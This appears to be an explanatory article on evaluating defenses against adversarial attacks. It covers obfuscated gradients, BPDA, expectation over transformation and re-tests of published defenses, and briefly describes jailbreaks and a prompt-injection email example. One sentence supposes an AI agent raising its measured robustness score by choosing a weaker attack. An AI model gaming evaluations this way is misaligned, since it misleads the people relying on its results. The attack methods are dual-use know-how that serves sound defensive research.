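# Weak Attacks in AI Safety Research and How to Reward Strong Ones

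## How robustness is measured and what a weak attack is

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as its makers intend while someone tries to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It now also covers large language models, which developers want to keep from giving dangerous help or following strangers' instructions. A defense is any change to a model or system that its makers hope will help it resist attackers. Defenses include filtering inputs, training on examples of attacks, trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model (unlearning), and trying to make its refusals survive further training by anyone who has a copy.

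Researchers test a defense by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails. That count depends on the attack as much as on the defense, and it has misled people for years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, says that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be incorrect.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

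An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a re-test of nine image defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the altered image be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier give it a label other than the true one. A common measure is the largest change to any single color value. These values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8, about 3% of the range, which a person will often miss. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an ordinary network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0% when the pictures are attacked within that limit.

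The attacker searches for such changes using the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error. He moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that this procedure, projected gradient descent, is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. An older method takes a single large step. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test, since its inventors never intended it as a strong attack and many defenses stop it almost completely.

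Attackers target language models by writing text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two main kinds of attack by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by wording a request so that the model gives help the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to sort her email, and one of the messages contains instructions telling the assistant to forward her private files. The injection succeeds if the assistant forwards them. Jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public, while injections mostly aim at one person's data or accounts.

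### The threat model

An attack can be scored only against a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a specific one. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not the reverse. Capabilities include how far the attacker may change an input. Without a threat model, they argue, the claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, a larger change, or one that is small only under another measure, may teach something useful but does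 not refute the claim.

The attacker's access to the model affects which attacks are possible more than any other part of the threat model. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and Nasr and colleagues divide this case further, since some systems return a score for every possible answer and others return only the finished text. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model that survives a good white-box test will also survive a black-box one, but a model that survives a black-box test may still fail a white-box one.

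Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the design of the defense. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the original version, which was about ciphers. In that version, security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everyone should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The principle is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist whose article *La cryptographie militaire* appeared in January 1883.

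The principle allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. For example, a defense may draw new random noise for each input, as long as the attacker knows the distribution. A single random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

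An attacker who knows how a defense works will use that knowledge, and static attacks do not test for this. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs made before the defense existed, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against the particular defense being tested. The tester works out why the defense stops existing attacks and changes the attack accordingly, for example by having it maximize a different measure of error, or by querying the model for labels when its gradients are useless. Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defense paper and think that tests against non-adaptive attacks have very limited value. An attack that is automated or uses a lot of compute is not necessarily adaptive. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers who run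 optimization attacks on language-model defenses typically take a generic algorithm from earlier work and leave it unchanged.

The attack budget is the compute, queries, training steps or human time that the attacker may spend. A "perturbation budget" is a separate limit on how far an input may change. The attack budget needed varies widely. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on standard image sets generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, that black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, and that in some cases a million gradient steps were needed. As a check, they suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished. Attacks on language models use even larger budgets. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient-guided attack that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens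 (words or fragments of words).

Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should limit the attacker's compute. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample resources because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much trouble it causes. In their view, a defense that can be broken by running a cluster of graphics processors for a day is not secure in the cryptographic sense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) counts computational effort among the attacker's capabilities because real attackers have to pay for it. Both positions are workable. A defense that forces attackers to use a hundred times as much compute has some value, provided the paper claims no more than that. The result is misleading when a tester runs a short attack for convenience and reports it as if no compute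 limit had applied.

### Robust accuracy and why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly when nobody interferes. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test images and its true label, and $S$ for the set of permitted changes, which includes making no change. Then

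$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any permitted change causes an error on that image. The sum averages these minimums over the images. Mądry and colleagues also take the worst case over permitted changes and average it over inputs, but they use a continuous measure of error instead of right or wrong, and they train their networks to keep that average small.

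In general, nobody can compute the minimum exactly. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public benchmark of image defenses, so in practice no known method remains practical as networks grow. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately.

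So evaluations use an attack to estimate the minimum. Given an image, attack $a$ returns one change $\delta_a$ in $S$. The value of the bracket at $\delta_a$ cannot be lower than its minimum over $S$. This holds for every image, so it holds for the average, and the accuracy $R_a$ measured under the attack satisfies $R \le R_a$. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better search can find more failures and lower the bound, but it takes more computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats this tradeoff between strength and computation as the central problem in designing attacks for evaluation. The argument also applies beyond images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a version for language models that uses random changes as the attack. The more often two random inputs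 within the permitted distance produce different outputs, the lower the upper bound on robustness, because the worst change succeeds at least as often as a random one.

In ordinary testing, a classifier's accuracy on a fresh sample of images is an unbiased estimate of its general accuracy, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. By contrast, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a measurement under attack always errs in the defense's favor, and that testing more images with the same attack does not correct this. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. One defense they tested, a filter that cleaned up images before classification, scored 75% when they re-ran its original evaluation on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and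 0% under a stronger attack with the same limit on changes. They also count the filter as progress against attackers who cannot see the model, which is a fair claim under that different threat model.

A high robustness score can result from a strong defense or a weak attack, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A score of zero is not ambiguous in this way, because the true figure cannot be lower. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can fail, while the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. For some networks, researchers can set a lower bound on robustness by proving that no change under a given size will alter the label. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but the proofs cover only the particular images tested, and when they wrote, the best unproven defenses appeared far more robust than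 any with a guarantee. Schwinn and colleagues expect the gap between proven robustness and robustness measured by attacks to be larger for language models, because of the models' size and the complexity of text.

The bound also assumes that the tester can recognize a success. This is easy for a picture with a known label, but for a jailbreak somebody has to decide whether the model's answer was harmful, and researchers mostly leave this to another language model. Schwinn and colleagues cite work that found such judges are often only slightly better than guessing. If a judge counts useless answers as successes, the defense looks worse than it is, and the measured figure is no longer a bound. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

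### An invented example

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly when nobody attacks it. Attack A makes it mislabel 120 of them, attack B makes it mislabel 300, and 70 images are in both groups. The classifier therefore fails on 50 images only under A, on 230 only under B, and on 350 under at least one attack.

| Attack used | Images broken | Images still right | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
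| A only | 120 | 880 | 88% |
| B only | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| Worst case for each image | 350 | 650 | 65% |

By definition, robust accuracy is the figure in the last row. An attacker who has both methods will use whichever works on a given image, so an image counts as safe only if it survives both. The average of the two scores, 79%, does not describe any attacker. *RobustBench* repeats Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark that had reported such averages. Carlini and colleagues ask for the per-image figure in every evaluation, though they add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to it, as B does here.

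The attack success rate is the share of broken images, here 35%. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that this rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%. If the 1,000 images were the ones the classifier got right out of 1,250, clean accuracy would be 80% and robust accuracy would be 52% (650 out of 1,250). The attack success rate on the 1,000 would still be 35%, so two papers can report different figures for the same result.

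Even 65% is only an upper bound, because some of the 650 survivors may have a permitted change that neither attack found. If a third attack broke 400 of them, the figure would fall to 25%. The third attack would have to work differently from the first two, since a near copy of B would fail on nearly the same images and barely tighten the bound. When a later attack lowers a published figure, the lower figure replaces it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that claimed 99% and fell to 80% in follow-up work. They say anyone comparing against it should use 80%, because the original result is wrong.

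### Weak attacks

A weak attack leaves a wide gap between measured and true robust accuracy. The same attack can be strong against an ordinary network and weak against one whose defense disrupts the attack's search, and Carlini and colleagues state that no attack is strongest in every case. Since nobody knows the true robust accuracy, researchers usually discover that an attack was weak only when someone finds a stronger one.

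White-box attacks on image classifiers generally defeat any undefended network completely, so testers can partly check an attack by running it on an undefended network. An attack that doesn't fully succeed there is clearly faulty. Schwinn and colleagues observed in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models typically fell well short of full success even against undefended models, and that human jailbreakers did better. A low attack success rate on a defended language model was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

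A weak attack makes a defense look more robust than it is, because researchers measure robustness by what the attack fails to break. Similarly, a badly tuned baseline exaggerates a new method's lead. Researchers may use a weak attack without intending to mislead. Schwinn and colleagues blame the habit of chasing benchmark numbers for a decade of defenses that only seemed to work. An AI agent that is rewarded for measured robustness and also chooses the attack can raise its score without improving the defense. In the invented example, it would gain 23 points by running attack A and leaving out attack B.

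## Obfuscated gradients in nine image defenses from ICLR 2018

By 2017, researchers had found it so hard to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly that some tried to detect and reject such images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who used a strong general-purpose attack without knowing that a detector existed. Against an attacker who knew the detector completely, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images that simple attacks produced. Under the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. An attacker who knew its parameters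 evaded it completely.

Carlini and Wagner's hardest case was a detector that ran the classifier many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied. They first attacked the classifier and the detector with a single combined objective, an approach that had worked on other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of their images. They found that the objective's value varied too widely for gradient descent. They then averaged the error over several copies of the network, each with its random choices frozen, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though these were still invisible, and they called this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector mostly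 passed an adaptive white-box test.

### The nine defenses

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a new set of defenses for its 2018 meeting. Three days later, according to a WIRED article carried by Zeus News, Anish Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, posted a web page claiming to have broken seven of them, including defenses from Google, Amazon and Stanford. In a talk on the project, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at the conference. They re-tested the nine that claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attackers. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one that claimed to withstand only black-box attackers.

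Two of the nine defenses, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant called cascade adversarial training, train the classifier on attacked images. The variant also reuses attacked images from an earlier network. Thermometer encoding rewrites each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones. A set of input transformations crops, compresses or partly rebuilds the image. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some of the network's units, and another defense randomly resizes and pads the image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN each use a second model, trained on ordinary images, to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. The last defense uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure based on the distances between an input and its neighbors, to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images.

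Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper. The attacker had access to the network and the defense, and knew the distribution of any random draws but not their outcomes. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, they required the attacker to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error, because mistaking one breed of dog for another means little.

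Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

### Shattered gradients and the approximate backward pass

At every step, a gradient-based attack runs forward through the network to compute the output for the current image, then backward from the output to the pixels, multiplying together the slopes of all the layers. One layer with a useless slope therefore makes the whole gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues found three forms of obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defense's design makes this failure unavoidable, whether or not the designers intended it.

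A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defense includes an operation whose output jumps. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero, and just above 0.70 a seventh 1 appears. The encoding was meant to make the network respond less linearly, because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to linearity.

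Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around this problem. The attacker runs the forward pass through the real defense, including its jumps. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the jumping operation with a smooth function that behaves similarly and uses its slope. The attacker then changes the image by a small step and repeats the process.

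A picture with one pixel $x$ between 0 and 1 is enough to show this. Suppose the defense rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, written $g(x)$, and the classifier then computes the score $f(g(x)) = 0.52 - g(x)$ and gives the correct label whenever the score is positive. The pixel starts at 0.42 and the attacker may move it by up to 0.2. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so the true gradient is

$$\frac{d}{dx}f(g(x)) = f'(g(x))\cdot g'(x) = (-1)\cdot 0 = 0,$$

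and an ordinary attack never leaves its starting point. But rounding changes $x$ only slightly, so the attacker can treat it as the function that returns $x$ itself, whose slope is 1. The approximate gradient is then $(-1)\cdot 1 = -1$, which tells him that raising the pixel lowers the score. With steps of 0.04 the attack goes as follows.

| Pixel | Rounded pixel | Real score | Score without the rounding |
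|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.58 | 0.6 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The classifier fails at 0.58, well within the limit. An attacker who skipped the rounding on the forward pass as well as the backward pass would have stopped at 0.54, believing the attack had succeeded, while the defended classifier still gave the right answer. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. When they used the approximation on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective. Even when applied correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

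*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported that combining its encoding with adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Buckman, Roy and colleagues had designed their own attack for the encoded inputs and trained the network on it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the roughly 80% accuracy with that attack, but got 30% with their own, which replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp. Adversarial training without the encoding does better than 30%. Training on the weaker attack had left the network vulnerable to the stronger one, so the weak attack made the defense worse and also overstated its accuracy.

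### Stochastic gradients and averaging

If a defense includes random steps, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. The resizing defense enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random size below 331, then adds blank pixels around it, in random amounts on each side, to reach a width of 331. If every whole-number size and every position of the picture is possible, there are 12,528 arrangements. A change that fools the classifier in one arrangement may not work in another.

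The designers had tried an attack over a small, fixed group of arrangements, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on the pictures that it had originally labeled correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues did not need to try them all. They used an earlier method called Expectation over Transformation, which looks for a change that works on average over the random transformations $t$:

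$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big].$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a small sample is enough to estimate it. So at each step the attacker draws a few new random transformations, computes the gradient under each, and moves the image in the average direction. The designers' attack used the same transformations at every step and overfitted to them. Redrawing them reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

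They also reject the designers' reasoning about the computation an attack needs, for much the same reason as Nasr and colleagues. Making each attack ten times slower does not make a defense more robust.

### Vanishing gradients and reparameterization

Some defenses run a long computation before classifying an image. For an attacker who backpropagates through it, this computation acts like an extremely deep network, in which the product of many derivatives shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely large.

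Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. Given a picture $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, using many steps of gradient descent from several starting points. It then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The designers attacked it by working backward through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change to $x$, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.

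Reparameterization avoids the search. The attacker looks only at images that the generator itself can produce, because a perfect search would return such an image unchanged. He varies $z$ to minimize

$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer and $c$ sets the balance between fooling it and staying close to the original. The backward pass now goes through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps for each image, which took under a minute, and always succeeded, with changes less than one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required.

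Reparameterization beat an idealized Defense-GAN but failed against the real one. The real search is imperfect, so it changed the adversarial images slightly, which undid the attack. BPDA succeeded against the real defense 45% of the time. Reparameterization therefore showed that the idea behind the defense was unsound, but it did not break any of the nine defenses as built.

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

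The table compares each defense's accuracy under its designers' strongest attack with its accuracy in the re-test. On CIFAR-10, the attacks used the common limit of about 8 color steps, or half that for cascade adversarial training.

| Defense | Images | Designers' result | Re-test in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
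| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | tested with a one-step attack only | 0% (later corrected) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
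| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

LID's designers tested it with an attack that included a penalty for a high LID score, and the attack never worked. The score depends on an input's nearest neighbors, which change as the input moves, so the gradient pointed in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues broke LID with an older, simpler method that ignored the detector and produced images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

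*Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), a talk that revisits these papers, reports that most of them gave about half their space to evaluation. Its slides show ordinary evaluation and evaluation under attack as two short programs, identical except that the second uses an attack to alter the test images. Both end with a claim of a state-of-the-art result if accuracy is high enough, and otherwise with an instruction to keep tuning. A researcher who follows the second program tunes the defense until it withstands the attack, but never tunes the attack against the defense. Some designers had considered a stronger attack and ruled it out. The designers of PixelDefend, for instance, judged an attack through their whole system infeasible because of vanishing gradients and the computation they required.

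### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect that the gradients, rather than the network, are stopping the attack.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. Many small steps should do at least as well as a single large one, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. The thermometer paper had this result in its own tests. Images that its authors had made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.
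- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. This happened in the designers' tests of both Defense-GAN and LID.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who picked random values within the limit would fool the classifier about one time in six, while the true gradient would never move him at all.
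- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

A tester can apply these checks without knowing how robust the defense really is. Each compares two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other if both are working. If it does worse, that suggests a fault in the attack. A defense that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat them as a sufficient test anyway.

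### Disputes and a mistake in the re-test

The WIRED article mentions some "academic back-and-forth" over details of the claims. The claims also changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of February 1, 2018, Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had examined all the defenses accepted to ICLR 2018 and that seven of eight relied on obfuscated gradients. The later version covers only defenses that claim white-box security and have no proofs, and the count is seven of nine.

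Athalye and colleagues report that LID's designers said they had meant it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. They accepted this but tested LID anyway, since a reader might try to use it as a defense. They also report that the designers of the input transformations suggested their defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the defender rebuilt the picture from patches of other images. This claim concerns a different threat model, so the re-test does not refute it.

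The most serious correction came two years after Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning for the work. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that they had attacked a faulty copy of SAP. Guneet Dhillon was the lead author of the SAP paper, and Carlini had written the copy and took sole responsibility for the error. SAP averages the network's output over many random runs, but Carlini's copy made only one. To keep its accuracy on ordinary images at about 83%, he had to sample twice as many internal units as the SAP paper prescribed, and having so many units active made the copy weaker than the real defense.

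After Dhillon and Carlini corrected the copy, the 2018 attack failed on most images. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's target label less than half the time. They then checked for the warning signs of obfuscated gradients and found that a black-box attack beat the white-box one, since 70% of adversarial examples made on the undefended network also fooled SAP. So they ran the forward pass through the real defense, with its random pruning, and took the gradient from the plain network, which is a form of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

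The count of six complete breaks therefore stands, but for two years the evidence for one of the six was wrong. A successful attack sets an upper bound on a defense's robustness only if it was run against that defense. Dhillon and Carlini say that the error should have been noticed as soon as the copy needed a different setting from the one in the paper, and that it was found only because both teams had released their code. They also caution against treating BPDA as a general solution, because its gradients are incorrect and a careless attacker often does worse with it than without it.

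### What held up

The re-test confirmed the published accuracy of two of the nine defenses, both of which train on attacked images. Cascade adversarial training had a published accuracy of only 16% at half the usual perturbation limit, because its designers had tested it with a strong attack. Plain adversarial training exceeded 70% at that limit. At the full limit, its accuracy in the re-test was 47%, about the same as its designers had measured and, by that measure, the strongest result among the defenses tested on CIFAR-10.

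Mądry and colleagues set out to choose the network's weights $\theta$ so as to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures the network's error on a picture $x$ with true label $y$, and $S$ is again the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. For each batch of CIFAR-10 pictures they start from a random point within the limit, run seven steps of projected gradient descent and then update the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. Each update needs about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. A theorem of Danskin's supports the method. If the error is smooth enough, the gradient at the worst-case picture also shows how to reduce the worst-case error. Real networks do not quite meet the condition, but the error on attacked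 pictures fell steadily during training.

An attacker has no reason to distrust this defense's gradients. It adds no discontinuous operations, randomness or depth, and the network differs from an ordinary one only in its weights. Mądry and colleagues' own tests show none of the reversals on the list of warning signs. Attacks with more steps did more damage, with accuracy at 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty. Pictures attacked using a separately trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%, so black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones. The researchers also started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it always ended at a similar level of error. From this, they conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better than projected gradient descent. They released their code and invited other researchers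 to attack the networks.

The strength of the attack also mattered in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with one-step attacks at the larger limits, it learned to recognize the narrow range of pictures that such attacks produce and had no robustness against attacks with more steps. Network size mattered too, as small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture to the same class.

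They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The network labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. An attacker could still make the network mislabel more than half of all images. Athalye and colleagues add that other researchers had found the method difficult to apply to datasets as large as ImageNet, and that training only on changes that are small for every pixel gives limited protection against changes that are small by other measures.

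## The 2020 re-test of thirteen defenses and the tests of attack strength that followed

After the 2018 re-test, researchers began to attack their own defenses more seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defense published in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from its designers, that about a third of those published in 2018 had, and that nearly all did by the time they wrote. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses again. All thirteen did worse than their designers had reported, most of them far worse.

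The thirteen defenses came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences. When two defenses shared an idea, Tramèr and colleagues kept only one, so the sample shows the range of ideas in use but does not measure what share of all published defenses would fail. According to their case notes, at least four of the thirteen papers had no analysis of adaptive attacks, so saying that "nearly all" had one is a little generous for this sample. The designers of twelve defenses replied and confirmed the results.

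The re-test needed no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without asking what attack their own defense required. In two cases, the designers had considered adaptive attacks but still chose the wrong one.

### A detector that compares an image with noisy copies

In 2019, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. If someone adds random noise to an ordinary picture, the classifier's scores should hardly change, whereas noise added to an adversarial example should change them a lot. Write $m(x)$ for the lead of the predicted class over some other class, that is, the difference between their scores on the image $x$. Leaving out a normalization step, the detector computes

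$$D(x) = m(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[m(x+\eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise, and rejects the image if $D$ is too large for any other class.

Suppose the detector rejects anything with $D$ above 2 (all numbers here are invented). An ordinary image might have a lead of 5 without noise and 4.5 with it, so $D$ is 0.5. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just after the label flips. The wrong label might then lead by only 0.2, and noise would push the image back toward its true class, so that the wrong label trails by 6 and $D$ is 6.2. Projected gradient descent keeps increasing the error until it reaches the limit on changes, so the wrong label might lead by 20 without noise and by 12 with it, and $D$ is 8. The designers had tried both kinds of attack. They had also averaged the gradient over the noise, which makes the wrong label steadier but still leaves its lead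 suspiciously large.

A successful attack has to produce an image whose lead is ordinary in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture from another class and changed the target image, within the limit, until the classifier's scores for the two matched. On CIFAR-10 this always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed, and a version that needs more computation, with ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, even though it flags some ordinary images by mistake. The designers' own attack had also averaged over the noise, but it aimed for a goal that produced suspicious images.

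### Averaging the wrong thing

Pang, Xu and Zhu published mixup inference in 2020. The defense blends each incoming picture separately with 15 others, using 60% of the original and 40% of the other picture, and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. The designers hoped this would dilute the attacker's change. Their strongest version used a network trained on attacked images, which kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without blending. With blending, it kept 63.4% against an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack.

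Tramèr and colleagues considered these two figures suspiciously close, since an attack designed for a defense should do much better than one that ignores it. The released code showed why they were so close. The adaptive attack made several adversarial images separately, each by a method that failed on its own, then averaged them. The paper's appendix described a better attack, which averaged the gradient over several blends, but the code did not run it.

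They therefore included the blending in the attack. At each of 50 steps, they drew new pictures to blend in, averaged the gradient over the blends, and moved the image by one color step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, so the blending had added at most 1.4 points to the network's robustness. They expected a longer attack to lower accuracy further but did not run one, because the blending made every step take a lot of computation.

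### Short attacks, misdirected attacks and weak training

A defense that trained several networks to make different mistakes had a simpler problem. Its designers ran many attacks, but most were close variants and took only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time on CIFAR-10, where it could change each color value by at most about 2.5 levels.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
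|---|---|
| Designers' attack, ten small steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The last two rows use an attack that did not yet exist when the designers published their defense. It starts from a badly distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves back toward the original. The results in the first five rows came from running the designers' own attack for longer, which alone lowered the accuracy from 48% to 7%.

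Other attacks had the wrong goal. One defense had a separate detector for each of ten classes and used only the detector for the predicted class, but its designers' attack tried to fool all ten at once. When the new attack targeted one class and its detector at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Another defense combined several networks through a logarithm that undid an earlier exponential. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but the rounding errors ruined the gradient, and removing them was the main step in an attack that took accuracy from 57% to under 5%. The defense's designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half its range. An attacker who can change pixels that much can turn any picture uniformly gray, so no classifier's true accuracy against such an attacker can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes.

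Training against a weak attack also harms a defense, as it had with thermometer encoding. ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 50% accuracy under its designers' attack when it was trained on attacked images. An attack that averaged the gradient over the random deletions reduced this to 32%, while the same network trained on attacked images without the deletions keeps over 40%.

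From these cases, Tramèr and colleagues draw an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Surviving an old attack is therefore only a basic check, even if it was adaptive when first used. They conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool can fully evaluate a defense.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

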